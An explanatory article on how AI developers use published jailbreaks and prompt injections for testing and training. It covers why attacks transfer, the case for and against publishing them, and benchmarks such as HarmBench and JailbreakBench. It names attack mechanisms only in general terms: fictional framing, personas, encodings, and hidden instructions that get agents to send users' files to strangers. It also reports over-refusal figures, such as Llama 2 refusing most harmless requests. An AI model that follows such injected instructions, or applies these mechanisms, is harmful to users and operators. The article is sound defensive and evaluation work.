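# Published jailbreaks as shared test and training data for AI developers

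## What published attacks are and how defenders use them

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, and many add separate software that blocks such requests or the answers to them. People keep finding ways past these safeguards, and many publish them in research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. A published attack is one whose prompts, code or method anyone can obtain.

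Someone who wants to misuse a model can copy a published attack, but a developer can also test its own model with that attack and use it to train a defence. People had already argued about whether publishing software vulnerabilities helps attackers or defenders more, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) considers the same question for AI research in general. In its framework, the answer depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would discover the knowledge by themselves.

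The balance may also differ between defenders. The largest AI companies employ red teams, people whose job is to attack the company's own models. Smaller developers train or fine-tune models without a dedicated red team, and application builders put products on top of someone else's model.

### The basic terms

A harmless example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose a company sells a maths tutor for schoolchildren that runs on a language model, and has set it up to give hints but never answers.

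A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. If a pupil puts question 7 in a bedtime story and the tutor ends the story with the answer, the pupil has jailbroken the tutor. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Here the pupil can be the victim instead of the attacker. A pencil maker might plant invisible text on a page about triangles, so that when the pupil asks the tutor to summarise the page, the summary ends by praising the company's pencils.

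Other sources use the terms more loosely. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP tied "prompt injection" closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and had widened the term by 2025. Blue41's *prompt injection 101*, a primer hosted by the Belgian university KU Leuven, calls jailbreaking a goal and prompt injection a method that can also be used for phishing or data theft. A public dataset labelled "prompt injection" may therefore contain either kind of attack, and a developer who trains a filter on it needs to check which.

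A transferable attack works on models other than the one it was developed on. The bedtime story would be transferable if it also got answers out of a tutor built on another company's model. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, like a story into which the pupil can insert any question from the algebra course. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models for the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

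That percentage is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. The judge is the classifier or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A guard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or both. The tutor's guard might block any reply that contains a finished solution. Blocking a worked example that the teacher wanted pupils to see would be over-refusal.

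Attacks also differ in how much work they take against each new target. An attacker writes a static attack in advance and uses it unchanged, but revises a dynamic attack based on the target's replies. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They say that dynamic ones can do better against the most robust models but take far more work, since each requires its own search against the live system.

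Most jailbreaks combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues list 67 building blocks: 23 that carry the harmful request, 21 that add something around it (such as a persona or false authority), 17 that change its encoding or medium, and 6 follow-up messages. Even with restrictions on which can be combined, these yield more than 100 million distinct attacks. A newly published technique therefore usually adds more than one attack. In their scheme, each of the 21 additions is either present or absent, so a 22nd would roughly double the count.

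### Why attacks transfer

The transfer of attacks between language models drew wide attention in 2023, when Zou and colleagues optimised strings of text against open-weight models (models anyone can download, run and alter) and found that the strings also worked on commercial assistants. Later results have been uneven. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,500 static attacks on flagship models from four companies. More than 200 were universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 400 on Grok 4.5, but none was on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These commercial services have several layers of defence, so when an attack fails, a filter may have blocked it rather than the model itself.

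Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack prompts (33 strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured an attack's strength on a model as the judge's average score over ten sampled responses. They also measured how similar two models' internal representations are, meaning the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input. For 10,000 harmless prompts, they found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's representations, then computed how much the two sets overlapped.

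Both quantities mattered. Among the most similar pairs of models, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other fairly well. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems closer to sufficient than to necessary. Many of the 20 models are close relatives (several are versions of Llama 3, for example), so the similarity measure may partly reflect shared ancestry.

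To test whether similarity between models makes attacks transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Measured similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and attacks transferred better afterwards across all three pairs. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a shared weakness in how models represent text, and that safety training alone will not remove it.

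In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest that separately built models resemble each other because networks that learn from similar data towards similar objectives end up mapping inputs to outputs in similar ways. Today's large models all learn from something close to the whole internet. This explanation is plausible, but neither group trained language models from scratch on different data to test it.

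Their main result is that whether an attack transfers between networks depends on whether it alters the input or the representation inside the network. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its representations in rotated coordinates. The first is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the input $x$ and $w$ is the weights that read it out. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is the rotation, and the two rotations cancel. Any change to $x$ then does the same harm to both networks. A change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, and for a random rotation these are almost unrelated. If the attacker picks the most damaging $\delta$ for the first network, the harm to the second averages zero, with a typical size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi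 H)}$ of the original for a representation with $H$ dimensions, or roughly 1% at 4,096 dimensions.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but their experiments mostly follow the pattern:

- They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the images transferred with little loss, and attacks on inner layers mostly failed to transfer.
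- Between independently developed language models, "soft prompts" (learned numbers fed straight into the network in place of words) hardly transferred at all. These attacks were unstable even on the model they targeted, which weakens the evidence.
- Text attacks optimised on two models that handle both images and text had success rates anywhere from 0 to 100% on 14 others, and tended to do better where the underlying language model was the same.

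This is consistent with the neighbour-overlap result. Rotation leaves a prompt's neighbours unchanged, so the two networks in the mathematical example would score as identical on the measure that Angell and colleagues used, and input attacks do transfer perfectly between them. Most published attacks are text, so they are input attacks, the kind that transfers.

Jailbreaks transfer more easily between models built from the same base. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama model in several ways and compared 13 versions of it. Even soft prompts transferred between the versions, and their representations were nearly parallel. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned from a public base inherits the base's jailbreak weaknesses, so organisations with no connection to each other can be vulnerable to the same attacks.

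The exact wording of a published jailbreak transfers less well than the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public attacks they collected because they expected providers to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. They treat the literature as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". Some mechanisms raised success rates on both susceptible models and across domains, while others raised them in one setting and lowered them in another.

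### What gets published, and what it is good for

Defenders use published attacks to test a system, to train a guard classifier, or to train the model itself to refuse (adversarial training). Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. The two training uses correspond to a distinction in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) between system-level defences, which add something around an unchanged model, and model-level defences, which change the model.

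| What is published | Testing | Training a guard classifier | Training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt collections | Ready to run, but stale once providers patch the wording | Supply examples of attacks; harmless examples must come from elsewhere | Developer pairs each prompt with a refusal |
| Code that generates attacks | Produces fresh attacks on one's own system, at a cost in computing | Replaces examples as they age | Lets the developer attack the model repeatedly during training |
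| Method descriptions | Need someone able to implement them | Same, then usable to generate examples | Same |
| Labelled datasets of attacks and harmless inputs | Show missed attacks and false alarms together | The most direct fit | Help to limit over-refusal |
| Taxonomies | Show which classes of attack a test leaves out | Guide the mix of examples | Guide the mix of examples |

Many releases fit more than one of these rows. Mazeika and colleagues released harmful requests, attack code and scoring rules together as a red-teaming suite, a fixed package for testing models. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted version first, then published the taxonomy and results without operational detail.

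Published attacks are also a skewed sample of all attacks. Derczynski, Novikova and Chen, who organised *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), write that industry deflects advanced attacks "without sharing details" while academics uncover new classes of technique. A developer that relies on public material therefore learns mostly from researchers and hobbyists, and much less from the attacks large companies see in their own traffic.

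### Who controls what

How much a defender can do with published attacks depends on which parts of the system it controls. A frontier developer that hosts its own model controls the weights, the filters and the logs of what attackers try. Timm and colleagues recommend that these developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal activations, screen inputs and outputs with independent filters, and train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Full control doesn't guarantee that a company will use it well, though. All four companies the researchers tested have it, and only two held up in the tests.

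A smaller developer typically fine-tunes an open-weight model. It can retrain its own version, put a filter in front of it and read its product's logs. But it didn't control how the base model was trained, and it may not know which weaknesses its version inherited. If it releases its own weights, it can no longer rely on the filter and logs, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

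Application builders have the fewest defenses. They write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), decide what input to let through, and can add a guard classifier if they find or buy one. OWASP advises that these measures help against prompt injection, but that preventing jailbreaks requires continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The provider makes those updates. A builder that finds a published attack works on its product can tighten its filter, complain to the provider, switch models or wait for a fix.

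### The case for publishing

The argument that publication helps defence on balance needs four premises.

1. *Attackers would find or share the attack anyway.* Timm and colleagues gathered part of their list from social media, forums and chat servers where people already trade jailbreaks. If would-be misusers read the same channels, a paper mostly informs the defenders.
2. *Defenders can turn the attack into protection.* They can test for it, train a guard classifier to recognise it, or train the model to refuse it, and they can't do any of these with an attack they have never seen.
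3. *The protection extends to similar attacks.* Blocking one string of text is worth little if a small change of wording defeats the block. The hope is that defences learn the mechanism, and that because models fail for shared reasons, a lesson from one model helps with another.
4. *The protection reaches those who need it.* A provider can update its hosted model for every customer at once, and anyone can install an openly released guard classifier.

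### The case against

The opposing argument runs through the same four points.

1. *Publication gives attackers something they would not otherwise have had, or not so soon or so cheaply.* Finding an attack takes skill that using one doesn't. When Timm and colleagues had an experienced red-teamer choose the combinations, 385 of 500 became universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, against 63 of 1,000 random ones. Know-how of that sort is what a good paper or repository passes on.
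2. *Defenders often cannot turn the attack into protection.* A software flaw usually has a specific repair, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns against assuming that AI research works the same way. If Angell and colleagues are right that the weakness lies in representations that models share, there may be no single hole to close.
3. *Attackers vary a published attack faster than defences generalise.* Transfer of the mechanism helps the attacker too: someone who understands why a technique works can rebuild it in new words and combine it with dozens of others.
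4. *The protection arrives late, or never, where it is most needed.* Builders wait for their provider, and copies of an old open-weight model stay as they were on the day of download. Meanwhile an attacker whom one model turns away can take the same published attack to the next.

The first premise matters more than the others in both lists. If attackers already have an attack, publishing it does almost no harm, and even a modest gain in protection justifies it. If they don't, the benefits described by the other three premises have to outweigh the harm, and a failure in any one of them can be enough to make publishing do more harm than good. For example, a filter may work well, but builders may never install it.

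## Testing a model with published attacks

To test a model with published attacks, a developer combines harmful requests with the attacks, collects the model's responses, has a judge score them and reports the attack success rate. The choices at each step can change the result a lot. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers, which overlapped so little that nobody could rank the attacks. They built HarmBench in 2024 partly to standardize these choices.

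### Choosing the harmful requests

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, written by hand after GPT-4 condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary. The requests ask for things that would break laws or widely held norms, on subjects from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright. Of the 510, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background document and 110 come with an image.

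A request that many people make for good reasons is a poor test item. Security engineers and ransomware authors both need encryption code, so few developers would want a model to refuse to write it, and Mazeika and colleagues filtered such requests out of HarmBench. They also wanted requests where a model would help more than a search engine. One of them tried to fulfill 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three sets using only Google. This worked for 50% and 55% of the requests from two older datasets, but for none from the third set, the HarmBench requests that come with a document.

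If developers keep adjusting a defence until it passes a known list of requests, the result mostly shows how well it handles that list. HarmBench therefore has a validation set of 100 requests for development and a test set of 410 for the final measurement, and its rules forbid tuning on the test set or on requests that mean the same thing. Nobody enforces these rules on a private team, which will be tempted to rerun the test set after every fix. To guard against this, the team can set some requests aside until the end.

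For their 2026 comparison of commercial models, Timm and colleagues assembled 360 requests of their own, mostly written by a language model. Half are technical questions whose harm doesn't depend on any stated intent, each rated by two outside experts. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where harmful procedures overlap with industrial and teaching ones. The researchers kept these requests partly because the models refused almost all of them when asked directly. That check is worth copying because an attack hasn't bypassed anything if the model gives the same answer to the plain request.

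Application builders need requests of their own. For example, none of HarmBench's 510 requests tests whether a maths tutor gives away homework answers. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that test prompts for a banking chatbot have to be about banking, and that attack success rate alone is of little use for comparing two different applications.

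### Choosing the attacks

HarmBench covers 18 attack methods from 12 papers. Some optimise a string of text against the model's internals, some use a second language model to write and revise prompts, and one is a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues also included the plain request as a baseline. They ran the methods on 33 models, 24 of which anyone could download.

A test that leaves out an effective attack can make a model look much safer than it is. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested four published attacks on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Three of them succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of the harmful requests, and the fourth on 90%. On GPT-4, the fourth attack succeeded on 78%, and none of the others exceeded 34%. A developer using only the other three would have concluded that Llama 2 resisted almost all jailbreaks.

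Static attacks have the advantage of needing much less compute. One of the strongest methods in HarmBench needed about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to produce a single attack on a small (7-billion-parameter) model. At that speed, one attempt at each of the 320 text requests in the test set takes about 107 GPU-hours, for one attack method on one model. Replaying a static attack requires the model to generate only one response per request.

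Timm and colleagues screened their attacks to reduce the number of responses they needed. Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 responses per model, so they first ran every attack on 40 requests, eight from each of five domains, which takes 60,000. An attack went forward in a domain only if it worked on at least four of that domain's eight requests. An attack with a true success rate of 75% passes this screen about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% passes about 0.5% of the time. The screen works well for finding universal jailbreaks, but the many weak attacks it removes may still matter to someone who wants to know how often a product misbehaves.

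### Generating the responses

A model can give different responses to the same prompt, and developers can cut a response short, both of which affect the score. Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so a rerun should give the same text. They also found that changing the number of tokens a model generates could shift ASR by up to 30 points when a test detects success by searching for stock refusal phrases, as many earlier papers had done. A plausible reason is that a longer response has more room for such a phrase. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens, by which point the ASR measured by their own judge had stabilized.

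Papers do not use a standard limit on response length. Chao and colleagues default to 150 tokens. Timm and colleagues allowed at least 8,192 and, for two models, 128,000. At 8,192, fewer than 0.1% of responses may have been cut off. Current models write much longer answers than those of 2024, and the harmful detail may come late in a response, so an attack success rate (ASR) at 150 tokens and one at 8,192 measure different things, even for the same model and attack.

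Greedy decoding makes a test repeatable but less realistic, because products usually sample their responses with some randomness, and an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies only to the session that produced it and may not reproduce, and they suggest averaging several runs. A test report should also state other settings, such as the system prompt and, for models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning. Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning levels because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. An application builder should test with its own system prompt and filters switched on, since its users interact with that combination.

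### Judging the responses

The judge needs a definition of success. In HarmBench, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing. Code with bugs counts, and so does a harmful answer with a warning attached, but a vague or very short answer doesn't. This is meant to measure safeguards separately from ability, so a model that tries to write malware fails the safety test even if the malware doesn't work. Timm and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a response to contain specific, usable guidance that fits the original request, but they did not check whether the guidance was accurate.

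Mazeika and colleagues openly released their judge, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper and between 64% and 75% for four other judges. Developers can keep using the same version of an open judge for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted one. They also released a weaker judge (88.6% agreement) for people developing attacks, so that nobody tunes an attack to fool the judge that scores it.

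HarmBench's judge did much worse on a different set of 300 responses, which Chao and colleagues used to compare six judges. The set included 100 harmless responses that superficially resemble harmful ones. The judge agreed with the human majority on only 78.3% of the set, mostly because it flagged so many of the harmless responses. A test made up entirely of harmful requests would probably trigger fewer of these false alarms, so the judge's accuracy depends on the examples used to measure it.

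Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to score each response on how far it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. A response counts as a jailbreak only if all three scores pass a threshold. To check this judge, five of the group's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand. They disagreed with the judge on 84, with 10 apparent false alarms and 74 apparent misses. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and sided with the judge on 18. That left 8 false alarms among the 354 responses that were not jailbreaks (2.3%) and 58 misses among the 246 that were (23.6%).

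Rechecking only the cases where the judge and the first labeller disagreed can only make the judge look better, because both may have been wrong about some of the cases where they agreed. The averages also hide differences by subject. The judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11% in cyber, and its false alarm rate was 7.6% in chemistry and below 3% in every other subject.

### Reporting the rate

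HarmBench defines the ASR of an attack method $g$ on a model $f$ for a harmful request $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big).$$

The method turns each request into $N$ test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The model's response to prompt $x_i$, up to $T$ tokens long, is $f_T(x_i)$. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the main reported figure is the average of these scores over all the requests.

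Suppose a developer runs one attack on 200 different requests and the judge marks six responses as successes. The ASR is 3%, but another 200 requests of the same kind could easily have produced three successes or ten. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With observed rate $\hat p$, sample size $n$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

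$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval here is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The better-known formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.6% to 5.4%, which is too low at both ends. It also fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson upper limit is 1.9% for no successes in 200 attempts and 3.7% for none in 100. For the Google search test, which had none in 20, it is 16%.

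The formula assumes that the 200 responses are independent. If the developer instead sampled ten responses to each of 20 requests, the ten responses to a request would tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same request, 200 responses carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.6% to 14%. Adding requests usually narrows the interval more than adding samples per request.

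A developer comparing two versions of a model needs about 750 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 3% to 6%. HarmBench contains fewer than that. Running the same requests on both versions and looking only at those where the result changed can reduce the number needed.

Attackers can also try more than one attack. If six attacks each break 3% of requests, and their successes are independent, the share of requests that at least one of them breaks is $1-0.97^6$, or about 17%. In practice successes overlap more than this, since some requests are easier to get past a model than others. The share would be 3% if all six attacks broke the same requests, and 18% if they never overlapped. The developer already has the data to count this share directly, and it is closer to a persistent attacker's success rate than the average over attacks is.

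### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two kinds of response make up an observed success rate: real successes that the judge catches, and failures that it wrongly flags. Write $t$ for the true rate, $r$ for the observed rate, $a$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the false negative rate. Then $r=t(1-b)+(1-t)a$, and solving for the true rate gives

$$t=\frac{r-a}{1-b-a}.$$

Corrected for the error rates of the FAR.AI judge, the observed 3% becomes $(0.03-0.023)/(1-0.236-0.023)$, or about 0.9%. If the model had refused everything, a judge with that false positive rate would still flag 4.6 of 200 responses on average, and would flag six or more about 31% of the time. So the six successes are weak evidence that the attack works at all. False positives accumulate over several attacks, so six attacks would appear to break about 13% of requests even if the model refused everything.

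The corrected ASR is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. The 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. At 1.1% the corrected ASR is 2.5%, and at 4.4% it is negative, which means that false positives could account for every success. The error rates also depend on how Timm and colleagues chose the 600 responses. For the two models that were easier to jailbreak, they drew about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. In a run where the judge flags fewer than half of the responses, this design tends to inflate the false positive rate and hide misses. For two models that were more robust, they drew 200 responses at random, and the judge wrongly flagged two (1%). With that rate, the observed 3% becomes 2.7%, about three times the first estimate.

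The FAR.AI judge overstates ASR when the observed rate is below about 9% and understates it above that, so an observed 60% corresponds to a corrected rate of about 78%. The table shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It lists the six judges that Chao and colleagues compared, and its last column gives the corrected rate when each judge reports 30%.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives | True rate behind an observed 30% |
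|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | None (false alarms alone exceed 30%) |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 25% |
| HarmBench's judge | 26.8% | 12.7% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 22% |

These error rates come from a set in which one-third of the examples were harmless, so they may not hold on another test and need checking before they are applied to one. But comparing two papers' success rates means little if the papers used different judges.

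### What HarmBench found, and where it stands

Mazeika and colleagues found that no model resisted every attack and no attack broke every model. Within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, robustness didn't depend on size, except on copyright requests, perhaps because small models can't reproduce the texts. The families differed a lot from each other, which the researchers attribute to training data and methods. For a smaller developer choosing an open-weight base, this suggests testing several families before paying for a larger model. Attacks also succeeded more often on requests that came with a background document, although a search engine could help least with those.

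HarmBench remains a reference point. Its code and requests are public, and its attack strings have been public since February 2024. In a 2026 review of the field, Srivastava and colleagues found it was one of five test sets in use for red teaming. But its attacks come from papers published by early 2024, and its judge, a version of Llama 2, can read only 4,096 tokens at once, half of the 8,192 that Timm and colleagues allowed for a single response. The same limits apply to its second use, measuring defences such as R2D2, the training method introduced with it. In 2026 it works better as a regression test, to check that a change hasn't reopened old vulnerabilities, than as a way to rank current models.

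### Publishing the attacks or withholding them

JailbreakBench is smaller and more open. It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, about half of them new and the rest from older sets including HarmBench. It also has an archive of the exact prompts that attacks produced, with the model's responses and the judge's verdicts. Anyone can load these, rerun them or submit more. Within two months of its preliminary release, researchers, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, were using its data.

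Chao and colleagues give three reasons for publishing the prompts: the code for most of the attacks was already public, a search engine could find most of the requested information, and developers can train models on the prompts to make them safer. They also showed the prompts to leading AI companies first. A prompt can quickly lose its value. In their data, a popular handwritten jailbreak worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna, an open-weight model, but on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had patched it.

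The archive also has 100 harmless requests, each on the same topic as one of the harmful ones. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them, and Vicuna refused 9%. Llama 2 was also among the most robust models in HarmBench, but part of that robustness may have come from a general tendency to refuse. Testers need harmless requests to distinguish that tendency from resistance to attacks.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that runs shared tests for the AI industry, has chosen to keep its attacks private. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The researchers tested 39 open-weight models on 1,200 public prompts covering 12 hazards, first unchanged and then rewritten with a range of attack tactics. The "Resilience Gap" is the difference between a model's share of safe responses in the two rounds. On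 average, the safe share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack. A few tactics caused most of the drop, so the result depends heavily on which tactics the testers include.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is weak. On 921 examples that the team had rewritten with the attack tactics, it passed 17.1% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe ones as harmful. If it had made false alarms that often on the unchanged prompts, even a perfect model would have scored only about 70% on them, yet the average was 79.9%. The judge must therefore make fewer false alarms on plain prompts than on rewritten ones. Some of the measured gap could come from the judge getting worse under attack, and the published figures don't show how much.

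MLCommons withholds the attack prompts to avoid enabling misuse, citing cybersecurity norms. This also stops developers from training on the test, but it is a serious drawback for smaller developers. Without the prompts, they can't run the attacks on their own version of a model. They also can't look up the base model they use, because the public results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, doesn't name the models.

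Version 0.7, from February 2026, sets out a method for classifying attacks and reports no new results. Each attack belongs to exactly one class, based on how it manipulates the model, and testers generate several variants of each attack. MLCommons also advises checking the judge separately for each class, because an average can hide systematic errors on one class. Goel and colleagues had planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a version 0.5 draft.

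### What a small team can run

A team without its own GPUs can start with JailbreakBench, whose software can run entirely on cloud-hosted models. It handles the prompts, responses and judging, with Llama 3 70B as the default judge. Replaying HarmBench's published attack strings also takes little compute, but generating new ones with its stronger methods takes the GPU time described above. Outside the academic suites, two open-source tools are NVIDIA's garak, which runs ready-made attacks and reports which ones succeeded, and Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for building such tests, including multi-turn ones. Before adopting any of these, a team should check when its attacks were last updated.

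The one advantage of a small test is that a person can read the output. If the judge flags six responses out of 200, someone can read those six in a few minutes and catch most of the false positives without the correction formula. Harmful responses that the judge missed are harder to find. If someone reads 50 of the other 194 and finds none, up to about 7% of the rest could still be harmful. With only 200 responses, it is probably easier to read them all.

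## What a good score on published attacks does and does not show

A developer could run every attack in a public suite, read all the responses by hand and correctly find that 1% of the attempts succeeded, yet still know little about how often a determined person, free to choose the attack, would succeed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (then called the US AI Safety Institute), gave an example in its *Technical Blog* in January 2025. The strongest public attack that its staff tried on an AI agent worked 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that they helped write for that agent worked 81% of the time.

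A low attack success rate on published attacks can mislead because providers patch the exact wording of well-known attacks, test items leak into training data, fixed attacks don't adapt as people do, and some test requests are only arguably harmful.

### Patches that cover only the wording

When a provider patches a jailbreak that has spread, the fix may cover little more than the text that circulated. The company behind the maths tutor might train it to refuse homework answers in bedtime stories while it still gives them in songs. A test that replays the bedtime story would then show a 0% success rate for the attack, even though pupils who have switched to songs still get the answers.

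A model can also learn to recognise the look of a jailbreak without paying much attention to the request inside it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts, first plain and then rewritten with 11 known attacks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts, which may be an example of this.

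Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations: the models may be robust, they may not have understood the rewritten prompts, the judge may have erred, or the models may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The published results don't show which of these is right. A developer who sees the same pattern can test the last explanation by putting harmless requests into the same attacks and counting the refusals. The benchmark's three smallest models (31 billion parameters or fewer) got worse by about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed on average.

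### Test items that leak into training

Public test sets are on the internet, where developers collect training data, and some developers train on them deliberately. The test then partly measures whether the model was trained on the questions.

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, includes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. They then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench and on a new set of harmful requests, filtered to minimize overlap with HarmBench.

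| Comparison | Fall in ASR on HarmBench | Fall in ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, after training on HarmBench | 27.9 points | 26.1 points |
| Newer models, compared with the older ones | 40.2 points | 36.0 points |

The researchers conclude that recent gains come mainly from better data, training and red-teaming, not from leakage. Their results support a slightly narrower claim. Fine-tuning older models on HarmBench alone reproduced more than two-thirds of the newer models' advantage, so exposure to public test data could account for much of it. But the older models improved almost as much on requests they had never seen, so they had mostly learned to refuse, not just memorised the items. About 2 points of the fine-tuned models' gain and 4 points of the newer models' gain did not carry over.

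The researchers chose both older models because they supposedly came out before HarmBench, but Qwen2.5 was released in September 2024, seven months after it. If Qwen2.5's training data included some of HarmBench, the experiment understates the effect of exposure to it. Testing the models on new requests also can't show how they would handle new attacks.

Guard classifiers show much larger gaps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several of them on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Sampling error can't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, since the 95% interval around 33.8% runs only from about 27% to 42%. The researchers suspect memorisation.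 The new prompts may also have been harder, because they hid the harm in context while the public ones were openly harmful. Probably both contributed, but the study doesn't establish how much each did.

A perfect score on published attacks is a reason to suspect memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, made no errors on a test set that overlaps with public data. The researchers take this as evidence of memorisation. Their own detector scored almost perfectly on a test that they acknowledge had some leakage, but its AUC was only 0.747 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) However, JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, so a detector trained to spot attacks may reasonably miss some of them.

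### Attackers who adapt

CAISI tested how well an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted prompt injection. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across hidden instructions to do something else, such as sending a user's files to a stranger. The October 2024 version resisted the known attacks much better than the previous one.

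CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then ran a red-teaming exercise. The team wrote attacks using some of the workspace tasks and measured the 81% on other tasks that it had set aside. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product.

Repeating an attack also raised the average success rate on five injection tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would succeed practically every time. So some injections seem to fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others fail at first and then work. A test with one attempt per item can't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

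The model in that test is two years old, but later results for newer models support the same conclusion. About a year after the first post, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. That result is not very informative by itself, because the number of successes differed sharply between models.

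The contest data also showed that attacks developed on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Academics develop many public attacks on open-weight models that are fairly easy to break, so a test set built from those attacks will make a stronger model look more robust than it is.

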